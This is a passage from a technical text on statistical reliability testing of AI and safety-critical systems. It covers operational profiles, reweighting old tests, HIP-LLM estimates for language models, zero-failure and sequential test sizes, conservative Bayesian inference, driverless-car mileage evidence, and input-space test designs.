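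The modeller next needs the marginal probabilities, which are how often each class occurs regardless of everything else. These can often be looked up. Weather services publish how often it rains, and railway institutes know how much of the network is high-speed line. For wind, the modeller need only name a family of distributions, because software can then calculate the probability of "strong wind" from the range of speeds that class covers. In Wiesbrock's illustrative model, 10 per cent of lines are urban and 40 per cent are freight, and left and right curves are equally likely.

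Marginal probabilities alone would allow snow on hot days, so the modeller also specifies how the attributes depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical rules, such as no snow when it is warm or hot. Others are tendencies, such as straighter track on faster lines, or temperatures that rise towards midday and fall afterwards. If several attributes seem to influence each other, as sun, temperature and wind do, the modeller adds a common cause, such as the time of day, and makes each attribute depend on it.

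Software then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the marginal probabilities and fits the stated dependencies as closely as possible. Suppose that it snows 5 per cent of the time and is cold 20 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, 4 per cent of all test cases would have snow in warm weather. The logical rule moves all the snow into the cold cases:

| | Cold | Not cold |
|---|---|---|
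| Snow | 5 per cent | 0 |
| No snow | 15 per cent | 80 per cent |

The totals for snow and cold haven't changed, and the chance of snow on a cold day is now 5/20, or 25 per cent.

A tendency needs one more number to set its strength. Wiesbrock numbers the classes of each attribute in order and gives a pair of classes i and j a starting weight of exp(−β(i − j)²), so pairs whose numbers are far apart get little weight. The software then rescales the rows and columns of this table until the marginal probabilities are right again. For example, if 30 per cent of track parts are on high-speed lines and 40 per cent of all parts are straight, β = 0 makes the attributes independent, and 40 per cent of high-speed parts are straight. This figure rises to 72 per cent with β = 1 and to 100 per cent with a very large β. If some real data are available, the modeller can choose the β that reproduces the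 correlation in them.

The software stores the result as a Bayesian network, a set of tables that give the probabilities of each attribute's classes for every combination of classes of the attributes it depends on. A whole railway would need far too many tables to write by hand, and splitting one class would mean revising every table that uses it. In a PEON, modellers change the marginal probabilities or the rule, and the software recalculates the tables.

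To sample a test case, the software draws the track category first, then the track parts given that category, and so on down the network. It then replaces each class with a concrete value drawn uniformly from the range the class covers. For example, a "fast" speed of 50 to 150 km/h might become 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the resulting description into images for the train's obstacle detector, and the AI-LOK research project has tried this with a rudimentary model.

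The main weakness is that the software has to fill in much of the joint distribution. With five classes of temperature and four of rainfall, the marginal probabilities leave twelve numbers in the joint table undetermined, and a rule such as "no snow when warm" settles only a few of them. The software chooses the rest using a mathematical convention about closeness, which is reasonable but isn't based on evidence about weather. The train model also ignores dependencies between moving objects, such as cars slowing down near a crossing, although these may matter a great deal to an obstacle detector.

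Wiesbrock leaves a thorough trial on a working system to later research. The best evidence so far is the pedestrian experiment, where rough frequencies did better than even coverage. In a separate experiment with an object detector, Wiesbrock and Großmann built test sets that covered every combination of two attributes, then three, then four. Each step made the test set less like the data it came from.

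### When to stop dividing classes

The class "cat" could be divided into "striped cat" and "black cat", and then "black cat" could be narrowed to "black cat at night". Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing classes until the system is likely to have the same failure rate on all samples from one class. This is a weaker requirement than the one for the braking system, where every speed in a range had to give the same result.

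However, the tester has to know how the failure rate varies before running the tests that measure it. Checking afterwards takes a lot of data. A tester needs about 2,300 tests in each half of a class to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one half fails 2 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five classes each make nearly 10 million combinations, most of which will never be tested. Wiesbrock accepts that nobody can meet the rule systematically with realistic resources, and advises making the model as fine as practical.

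Breaking the rule does not distort the average if the tests within each class are distributed as they are in use. It matters when they are not, for example when concrete values are drawn evenly across the class. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles at speeds between 50 and 100 km/h and 5 per cent between 100 and 150 km/h, and trains in the "fast" class, which covers both ranges, spend 90 per cent of their time in the upper one. The true failure rate for the class is 4.6 per cent, but an even draw gives an estimate of 3 per cent. The modeller should either split the class at 100 km/h or draw speeds from a realistic distribution.

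Some classes need splitting for fairness. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system fails one group 200 times as often as the other. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately. Giving all skin colours equal weight in the test set, as Wiesbrock and Großmann had earlier suggested, is not enough, because the groups in this example already have equal weight. Within each group, a PEON can supply the profile of everything else, such as weather and distance.

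### Reusing old test results

Many projects already have test results that follow no profile. The tester can sort the old tests into the profile's classes and reweight the results by share of use, as with the dogs and cats. Suppose that an obstacle detector has been through 1,000 tests:

| Weather | Share of use | Old tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 per cent | 400 | 4 | 1 per cent |
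| Rain | 20 per cent | 300 | 9 | 3 per cent |
| Fog | 8 per cent | 300 | 30 | 10 per cent |
| Snow | 2 per cent | 0 | – | unknown |

The raw failure rate is 4.3 per cent because the old tests had far too much fog. Clear weather, rain and fog together contribute 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.08 × 10, or 2.1 percentage points, to the failure rate in use. Snow could add between 0 and 2 points. The overall failure rate in use is therefore between 2.1 and 4.1 per cent before allowing for sampling error, so the tester can't tell whether the detector meets a limit of 3 per cent.

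Reweighting fails here because there are no tests in snow to weight. The tester can run new tests in snow, count all snow as failure, or merge snow with fog and assume that they are equally difficult. Leaving snow out and rescaling the other weights means assuming that the detector does as well in snow as it does on average in the other weather. Wiesbrock's report states the condition that every class must have tests, but applies it to the opposite calculation, which predicts an old suite's score from the profile. The condition is needed for reweighting.

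Reweighting also corrects only for attributes that somebody labelled. If all 300 tests in rain took place in drizzle, the label "rain" does not show that heavy rain was never tested. Old tests therefore often need finer labels before they are reweighted, but adding these usually takes less work than collecting new tests.

### Language models with open-ended use

Nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose language model, but it may be possible to estimate how often they ask for broad kinds of help. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, and to Clio, a system that gathers statistics on AI use while protecting privacy. Their own method, HIP-LLM, has three levels. The whole model's use divides into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. If θ is the success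 rate in a subdomain, Ω the subdomain's share of its domain, and W the domain's share of all use, then

success rate in a domain = Σ Ωθ

overall success rate = Σ W × (success rate in the domain)

This is the weighted average over strata, applied twice. The new part is how HIP-LLM estimates θ for subdomains with few tests. It assumes that the subdomains of one domain have success rates scattered around a common mean μ. A second number, ν, says how closely they cluster, and acts like a number of earlier observations. For given μ and ν, a subdomain with C successes in N tests has an estimated success rate of

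(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The fewer tests a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from neighbouring subdomains rather than its own. Estimates do not use results from other domains, on the grounds that failures at coding are weak evidence about failures at law.

Experts rarely know μ or ν exactly, so HIP-LLM gives each a probability distribution and lets the parameters of those distributions vary within intervals. It repeats the calculation for many combinations of parameter values and reports the highest and lowest results, an approach known as imprecise probability. In a simplified example, μ can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 and ν anywhere from 30 to 100. Six successes in ten tests then give an estimate between 75 and 87 per cent, which mostly reflects the experts' opinion. With 600 successes in 1,000 tests, the range is 61 to 63 per cent.

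Anyone using the method should check the extreme combinations of parameter values, because these can give success rates the expert never intended. In one example in the paper, an expert expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9. The paper represents this with a parameter a between 8 and 18 and a parameter b between 2 and 4, where the expected rate is a/(a + b). But a = 8 and b = 4 give a rate of 0.67.

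The usage shares W and Ω may also be uncertain. HIP-LLM allows for probability distributions over them, but its theorems treat them as fixed and its experiments try several values. A tester who is unsure of the shares can draw many plausible sets of them and recalculate the result for each.

The experiments used two coding benchmarks and two reading comprehension benchmarks. The researchers had no data on real use, so they set each category's share of use by its number of benchmark questions, which gave 15 per cent for coding and 85 per cent for reading comprehension. They say this would not be suitable for a real deployment, where the overall success rate depends on the actual shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall success rate of about 81 per cent with the benchmark shares, but the same answers would give 68 per cent if coding made up half of use.

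A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6 per cent gives only weak evidence about the value of a good profile. With up to 1,000 tests per subdomain, a standard Bayesian estimate was 1.3 percentage points off when it used shares based on data-set size and 0.8 points off when it used the true shares. With ten times as many tests, the true shares gave the larger error, 0.7 points against 0.5, presumably by chance. Some of HIP-LLM's results for the larger samples can't be right, because two of its ranges for the median lie entirely below the matching 90 per cent intervals. For the real models, the paper ranks GPT-4o second overall, but its published accuracies and shares put GPT-4o last, at 68 per cent. The three-level structure is useful, but these experiments don't show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods.

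### How much a wrong profile matters

If ŵ is the share of use that the tester assumes for a stratum, and w is the true share, the resulting error in the failure probability is

Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ) pᵢ

In the obstacle-detector example, suppose fog makes up 12 per cent of use and clear weather 66 per cent, instead of the assumed 8 and 70. The detector fails 9 percentage points more often in fog than in clear weather, so the true failure rate is 0.04 × 9, or 0.36, percentage points higher than the estimate. In general, the error is at most the share of use assigned to the wrong strata, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates.

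A wrong profile therefore causes little error in the estimate for a system that performs evenly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues raised the share of the harder reading questions from 10 to 90 per cent of the reasoning domain. Based on their published accuracies, this lowers the estimate by about 29 percentage points for GPT-4o, whose reading scores are uneven, but by only about 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Research into the profile is most valuable for strata where the system does much better or worse than average.

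Sometimes the tests show no failures at all, and there are no differences between strata to go on. Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo published conservative confidence bounds in 2017 for systems whose test profile differs from the operational profile. A simple bound of this kind is easy to derive. If stratum i has nᵢ independent tests and failure probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing no failures anywhere is at most exp(−Σ nᵢpᵢ). This is below 5 per cent unless Σ nᵢpᵢ is at most 3.0. The worst case that remains has all the failures in the stratum with the fewest tests for its share of use, so with 95 per cent confidence

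p ≤ 3.0 × (the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ)

If 3,000 tests match the operational profile and none fails, the bound is 0.001. If snow makes up 2 per cent of use but got only 15 of the 3,000 tests, the bound rises to 3.0 × 0.02/15, or 0.004.

The same formula helps when the tester knows the profile only roughly. For example, the tester may know that clear weather makes up at most 80 per cent of use, rain at most 25, fog at most 12 and snow at most 5. These limits add up to 122 per cent. If the tester divides the 3,000 tests in proportion to the limits, no stratum's share of use can exceed 1.22 times its share of the tests. If no test fails, the bound is about 0.0012 for every profile within the limits, only about a fifth higher than if the tester had known the profile exactly.

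## How many tests are enough, and when to stop

The factor of 3.0 in the bounds for failure-free tests is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05. It comes from the simplest rule for choosing the number of tests. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, it gets through n tests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that p₀ is the highest acceptable failure probability, and that the tester passes only systems that never fail. A system at or above the limit then passes at most a share α of the time if

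(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

With p₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.05, n is 2,995. A tester who runs 2,995 tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. For 99 per cent confidence, n rises to 4,603. The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it misses one in five, the number of tests needed for 95 per cent confidence rises from 2,995 to 3,744.

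This plan rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 inputs, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a system must be about 58 times better than the limit. The tester can make the plan fairer by allowing some failures, at the price of more tests. If the plan allows c failures, n must be large enough that a system at p₀ has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing c times or fewer. For p₀ = 0.001 this gives:

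| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a system at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22 per cent |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31 per cent |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39 per cent |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57 per cent |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77 per cent |

### Two kinds of error

A test can pass a system above the limit, giving the user a worse system than promised, or reject a good one, forcing the developer to delay or rebuild it. The plans in the table fix the user's risk at 5 per cent but do not control the developer's risk.

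Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both. The tester names the limit p₀ and also p₁, the failure probability expected of a good system, for which the report suggests half of p₀. If α is the chance of rejecting a system at p₁ and β the chance of accepting one at p₀, then

n ≥ ( z_α √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 when α is 5 per cent. With a failure-rate limit of 0.01, an expected failure rate of 0.005 and both risks at 5 per cent, n is about 3,130, and the system passes if it fails at most 22 tests. The zero-failure rule needs only 299 tests for the same limit, so protecting the developer as well as the user takes about ten times as many tests. In Wiesbrock's formula α is the developer's risk, but in the zero-failure formula it is the user's risk, so a plan should state both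 risks in words.

Most of the tests are needed because the gap between 0.005 and 0.01 is small. If the developer expects a failure rate of 0.001 instead, 628 tests with up to two failures allowed keep the user's risk at 5 per cent and the developer's below 3 per cent. A developer who can build in a wide margin of safety therefore needs fewer tests.

A formula that estimates more than the tester needs to know can require many more samples than necessary. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling. In one example, the goal was to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that a network's output stayed within a set distance of zero for 99.9 per cent of inputs. One formula required 3,800,452 samples because it estimates the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.1 percentage points, whatever its shape. Another required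 12,510 because it only finds a distance that at most 0.1 per cent of outputs exceed. The zero-failure rule needs 6,905 samples to test the original claim.

Testers of ordinary software sometimes stop when new tests no longer reach new parts of the code. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculated an upper bound on the number of random tests needed to get to that point, and checked it on 7,198 units of Java code and a simulated self-driving car. Testers can use the bound to decide when to stop looking for new behaviour, but it does not limit the probability of failure. It is also of little use for a neural network, which runs almost the same code on every input.

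### Looking at the results early

Extending a test plan after a failure gives a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 failure-free tests, sees one failure, and carries on to 4,740 tests because that plan allows one failure, then to 6,290 if another turns up. Each plan is sound if the tester chose it beforehand, but switching between them raises the chance of passing a bad system. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes the first plan 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 7.6 per cent if the tester allows one extension, and to about 11 per cent with three. If the tester recalculated the bound after every test and could continue indefinitely, the system would be certain to pass eventually.

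Stopping early to reject a system does not add to the user's risk. Under the zero-failure rule, one failure is enough to reject the system, and further tests can only help find out what went wrong.

Sequential tests let the tester look after every result without inflating the error. Abraham Wald devised the best known, the sequential probability ratio test, for inspecting military supplies in the Second World War. After n tests with k failures, the tester calculates how much more likely the results are for a good system than for one at the limit:

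R = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With α and β as in Wiesbrock's formula, the tester accepts the system once R reaches (1 − α)/β, rejects it once R falls to α/(1 − β), and otherwise runs another test. If α and β are both 5 per cent, these thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

For p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.005, each failure halves R and each success raises it by about half a per cent. A system that never fails passes after 585 tests, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 139 tests. Five failures in the first 108 tests are enough for rejection. On average, a system with a failure probability of 0.005 needs about 1,710 tests and one with 0.01 needs about 1,360, compared with 3,130 for the fixed plan. The average peaks at about 2,480 tests for systems with a failure probability between these two values, which are the hardest to judge. A single run can last much longer than the average, so testers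 usually set a maximum number of tests. They must include this maximum in the plan because it slightly changes the two risks.

Checking R repeatedly is harmless because, for a system at the limit, R averages 1 over many repetitions of the test, no matter when the tester stops. If R reached 19 in more than one repetition in 19, a tester who stopped whenever it did would get an average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever passing such a system is therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3 per cent.

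### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p based on what is known before testing, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. Testing can stop when the posterior probability that p is below the limit reaches, say, 95 per cent. The posterior depends on the number of tests and failures but not on why the tester stopped, so the tester may check the results at any time.

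With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 2,994 failure-free tests give a 95 per cent probability that p is below 0.001, one test fewer than the classical rule requires. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone with no particular opinion, puts more weight on very small values, so about 1,920 tests are enough. When there are few or no failures, the choice of prior can reduce the number of tests required by a third.

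Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs in repeated use, object that a Bayesian who keeps looking at the results can pass a bad system too often. With the uniform prior, the stopping points are almost the same as those of the tester who kept extending the test, and a system exactly at the limit again passes about 11 per cent of the time in four looks. The prior is also a matter of opinion, and a developer has a reason to choose a favourable one.

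Bayesians reply that users want to know how many of the accepted systems are bad, which a frequentist guarantee does not provide. Suppose one in 20 systems sent for testing has a failure probability of 0.0001, and the rest are just over the limit of 0.001. The zero-failure test passes 74 per cent of the good systems and 5 per cent of the others. More than half of the systems that pass are then over the limit, even though the test's error rate is no higher than planned. If systems are instead accepted only when the posterior probability that they are within the limit is at least 95 per cent, at most 5 per cent of those accepted will be over it, whatever the stopping rule, provided the prior correctly describes the systems sent for testing.

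The reply is right about what users want to know, but it depends on a credible prior. Zhao and colleagues note in their paper on scenario-based testing that various standards require frequentist estimates, and that Bayesian estimates are only as reliable as their account of prior knowledge. If a developer and a user distrust each other, a sequential test they agree on in advance is easier to defend.

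### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few testers can justify a complete prior, but many can justify part of one. For example, a tester might be 90 per cent confident that a system meets its engineering target because similar systems built in the same way did so. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only this partial belief. The tester considers every prior consistent with the belief and reports the lowest posterior confidence any of them gives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tests with failures and applied it to self-driving cars.

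Let ε be the engineering target, θ the prior confidence that p is at most ε, and p₀ the limit to be shown, which is higher than ε. After n failure-free tests, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ at ε, because a clean record is less likely there than at any better value. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p₀, where a clean record is most likely for a system over the limit. The posterior confidence that p is at most p₀ is then

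θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln[ (C/(1 − C)) × ((1 − θ)/θ) ] / ln[ (1 − ε)/(1 − p₀) ]

For a limit of 0.001, a target of 0.0001 and 95 per cent confidence:

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 10 per cent | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence reduces the classical requirement of 2,995 tests by almost three quarters, while weak prior evidence nearly doubles it. No number of tests can support a claim that the failure probability is below the target, ε, because the prior belief doesn't rule out a failure probability of exactly ε.

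A single failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. After a failure, the worst prior is one under which a system that meets the target almost never fails, so the failure is strong evidence that this system missed it. To limit this pessimism, the tester has to justify a lowest possible failure probability. If that is one in a million, the number of tests in the first row of the table rises from 830 to about 7,660. If it is zero, no amount of further testing restores any confidence.

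Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that vague records can hide this problem. They consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's planned movement is safe, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a finite number of correct decisions brings the confidence back to 95 per cent. If the log also records which kind of failure it was, the same prior beliefs leave the confidence permanently at zero, because they allow for a good monitor that practically never fails in that way. With a justified lower limit on the probability of each kind of failure, confidence can recover in both cases.

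Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst-case prior also depends on the claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that p is below 0.001 generally differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of no failures in the next 1,000 uses. A tester who reuses a worst-case prior for a different claim can get an overly optimistic result.

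### Failure rates too low to test

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p₀, and some systems would need too many to reach the required confidence. Civil aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years.

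Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate such rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used a Bayesian argument. If a tester starts with no strong opinion and sees no failure in t hours, the chance of no failure in the next m hours is about t/(t + m). A record of 1,000 failure-free hours therefore gives an even chance of another 1,000, but almost no information about a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development practice, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof, and judged none of them able to close so large a gap.

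In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argue that the popular method of combining separately written versions of a program doesn't remove the need for an infeasible number of tests. If three teams each write a version and the system uses the majority output, it should fail very rarely, as long as the versions fail independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so a tester would have to show that joint failures are rare enough, which would take an equally infeasible number of tests.

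Conservative Bayesian inference is also subject to this limit, because it needs prior evidence that the system meets a target even stricter than the one claimed. Some methods need far fewer runs to estimate the rate of rare failures, but they rely on extra knowledge of where or how the system fails. Faster computers have made larger numbers of tests feasible for systems that take little compute to run. Three million automated conversations with a language model could support a claim of at most one serious failure in a million, if the conversations are independent and the oracle catches the failures.

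### What driverless mileage supports

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

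Zhao and colleagues recalculated the required mileage using the conservative Bayesian method. A tester who was 90 per cent confident beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles of driving to show that a car is 20 per cent better than human drivers. At that distance, a car that really is 20 per cent better has only about an even chance of passing. Wiesbrock's formula requires about 22 billion miles to keep two risks at 5 per cent each: passing a car that is no better than human drivers, and failing one that is 20 per cent better.

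Driving the 275 million miles is now feasible. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

The figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. If every fatal crash counts regardless of fault, one death raises the required mileage to about 435 million miles. If crashes that the Waymo car did not cause are left out, the same must be done for human drivers. RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.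 The mileage does not yet show that Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Through June 2026, Waymo counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With so many crashes, chance alone could move the reduction by only about three percentage points either way.

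Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. The company's figures imply roughly three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 60. Even with so few crashes, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the expected number is below eight, which would be a reduction of more than 85 per cent if the human benchmark is right.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found fewer crashes, though the difference was smaller. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which is 68 per cent fewer for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The main doubt now is whether the human and driverless figures are comparable. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*,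 points out that crash data on human drivers are easy to get, while data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through.

A single city can provide too little data to support any conclusion. By Waymo's estimate in CleanTechnica, human drivers covering its miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time. With no crashes observed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is 3.0, so the Atlanta record alone cannot rule out a crash rate 2.5 times the human rate (3.0/1.2).

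### Independent tests and a constant rate

All the sample sizes above assume that every test, or every mile, has the same chance of failure, and that one failure does not make another more likely. Real driving meets neither condition exactly. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety record is improving, so its total mileage mixes periods with different crash rates. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result. An average over several cities can be correct for the whole fleet without matching the crash rate in any one city.

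Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a first approximation for a finished car in unchanging conditions. They suggest the rate might stay constant even while the learned parts of the car change, if a simple, unchanging safety system prevents most accidents. But they warn that a rate that has looked constant so far is not enough to justify the assumption. After an update, the tester has to work out which old results still apply.

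Failures that come in clusters make a clean record less informative. Suppose that after one failure the next test also fails with probability λ. The failures then arrive in groups with an average size of 1/(1 − λ), so there are fewer separate occasions on which a tester could notice that something is wrong. The zero-failure rule becomes approximately

n ≥ 3.0 / ( p₀(1 − λ) )

For p₀ = 0.001, n doubles to about 6,000 if λ is 0.5, and rises to about 30,000 if λ is 0.9. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a conservative Bayesian method to allow for this. The tester states how confident they are that successive results are positively or negatively correlated, then takes the worst case that fits those beliefs.

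If there are enough failures, a breach of either assumption shows in the data. To check, the tester can divide the tests into batches in the order they ran. Suppose 3,000 tests in 30 batches produce 30 failures, an average of one per batch. If the failures are independent and the rate is constant, the variance between batches should also be about one. The tester divides the variance by the mean and multiplies by 29, one less than the number of batches. When both assumptions hold, the result exceeds 42.6 only about 5 per cent of the time. A variance of three gives 87, which indicates that the failures are clustered or the rate differs between batches.

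The timing of failures can reveal a gradual trend. If the failure rate is constant, the average position of k failures in a run of n tests should be near n/2, with a standard error of n/√(12k). For 12 failures in 6,000 tests, the expected average is 3,000 and the standard error is 500. An average of 2,000 would therefore be two standard errors early, which suggests that the system is improving or the later tests are easier. Comparing failure rates between cities, software versions or types of input can then help find the cause.

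None of these checks works when there are no failures, which is when testers rely most on the assumptions. Testers then have to design the test to ensure independence. They can draw inputs separately from the profile, run them in random order, start each one in a fresh session and keep the software version fixed until the test ends.

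## Placing test points in a continuous input space

Independent draws from the operational profile are spread unevenly. If a tester divides the input space into 1,000 parts that are equally common in use and draws 1,000 inputs, about 368 parts will get no test, while others get three or four. The estimated failure rate is still unbiased, and its precision doesn't depend on how many factors describe an input. For a system that fails on 1 per cent of inputs, 1,000 draws give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, whether each input is two numbers or a photograph. But the untested parts may contain failures, and there are several ways to spread the tests more evenly.

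### Grids and other even designs

In a grid, the tester picks a few levels of each factor, such as speed, distance and brightness, and tests every combination. A grid is certain to find any box-shaped region of failures at least one step wide in every factor. But ten levels of ten factors make 10 billion points, which would take nearly four months at 1,000 tests a second. A budget of 1,000 tests is slightly too small for even two levels of each. The full grid also tries only ten speeds. If these are multiples of 10 km/h, the grid would miss a detector's failures between 82 and 88 km/h. Grids are best for two or three factors, where they can map the boundary between success and failure. A fixed grid involves no random choice, so it gives no confidence bound.

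A tester can keep the bound by dividing the space into n cells that are equally common in use and drawing one random input from each. If cell i has failure probability pᵢ, the chance that every test passes is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ

The inequality holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The zero-failure rule therefore remains valid and is usually slightly stricter than necessary. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report a proof that allocating tests in proportion to the size of each part is the only allocation that is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures lie. They measure size by the number of inputs, but the argument also works if size is measured by share of use.

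Running one test in each equal cell of the input space improves most on random testing when the failures exactly fill one cell. With 1,000 cells, this method is then certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests find at least one 63 per cent of the time. Typical gains are much smaller. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, one test per cell was about 7.5 per cent better than random testing on average and 27 per cent better at most.

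Latin hypercube sampling spreads tests over many factors without needing a cell for every combination. To place 1,000 tests, the tester divides the range of each factor into 1,000 slices that are equally likely to occur in use. The tester then combines slices of different factors at random, using each slice in exactly one test. If the factors are independent, the estimate is unbiased and at least as precise as one from 999 independent draws.

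The design's gain in precision over independent draws depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a detector always fails in the fastest tenth of journeys and nowhere else. Exactly 100 of the 1,000 tests fall there, so the estimate has no sampling error. If the detector instead fails only when speed is in its top tenth and fog is in its thickest tenth, the variance is only about 18 per cent lower than with independent draws, because the design fixes the number of fast tests and the number of foggy tests but not the number that are both.

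The zero-failure rule doesn't apply to Latin hypercubes, because the tests are not independent. For example, a system might fail whenever speed and fog are both above their medians or both below. Half of all inputs then fail, so two independent tests both pass a quarter of the time. Two Latin hypercube tests both pass half the time, because they either both land in the failing half or both miss it.

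Low-discrepancy sequences also aim to spread points evenly over combinations of factors. Discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the points and its share of the space, over all boxes with one corner at the origin. For one factor that runs from 0 to 1, a common sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so new points keep falling into gaps. For smooth functions of a few factors, the error in an average over n points shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random draws. But a pass/fail result jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a failure region, and the usual bound on the error generally doesn't cover such jumps. With d factors, the bound also scales with (ln n)ᵈ/n, which for ten factors keeps rising until n passes 22,000.

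A tester can get error bars from either design by making, say, ten separately randomised versions with 100 tests each and comparing the ten estimates. Both designs need a short list of numerical factors, such as the settings of a simulator, so they are little help with free text, which has no natural axes.

### Covering combinations of factors

Some factors, such as weather or type of road, come in classes instead of numbers. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of classes for any t factors appears at least once. With three factors of two classes each, four tests cover every pair: a dry day in town, a wet day in the country, a dry night in the country and a wet night in town. Testing every full combination would take eight, and the difference grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with five classes each have nearly 10 million combinations, but fewer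 than 50 tests can cover all the pairs. Fifty tests with randomly chosen classes would miss about 13 per cent of the pairs.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method relies on most failures coming from interactions between only a few factors. If two settings of an ordinary program always cause a crash together, an array that covers all pairs will expose it. But the array can miss a failure if a neural network fails on only some of the inputs in a class. For example, if a detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles on foggy nights, a single foggy-night test will pass 98 per cent of the time. The array also does not weight combinations by how common they are, so its raw failure rate does not estimate the failure probability.

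### Keeping tests apart

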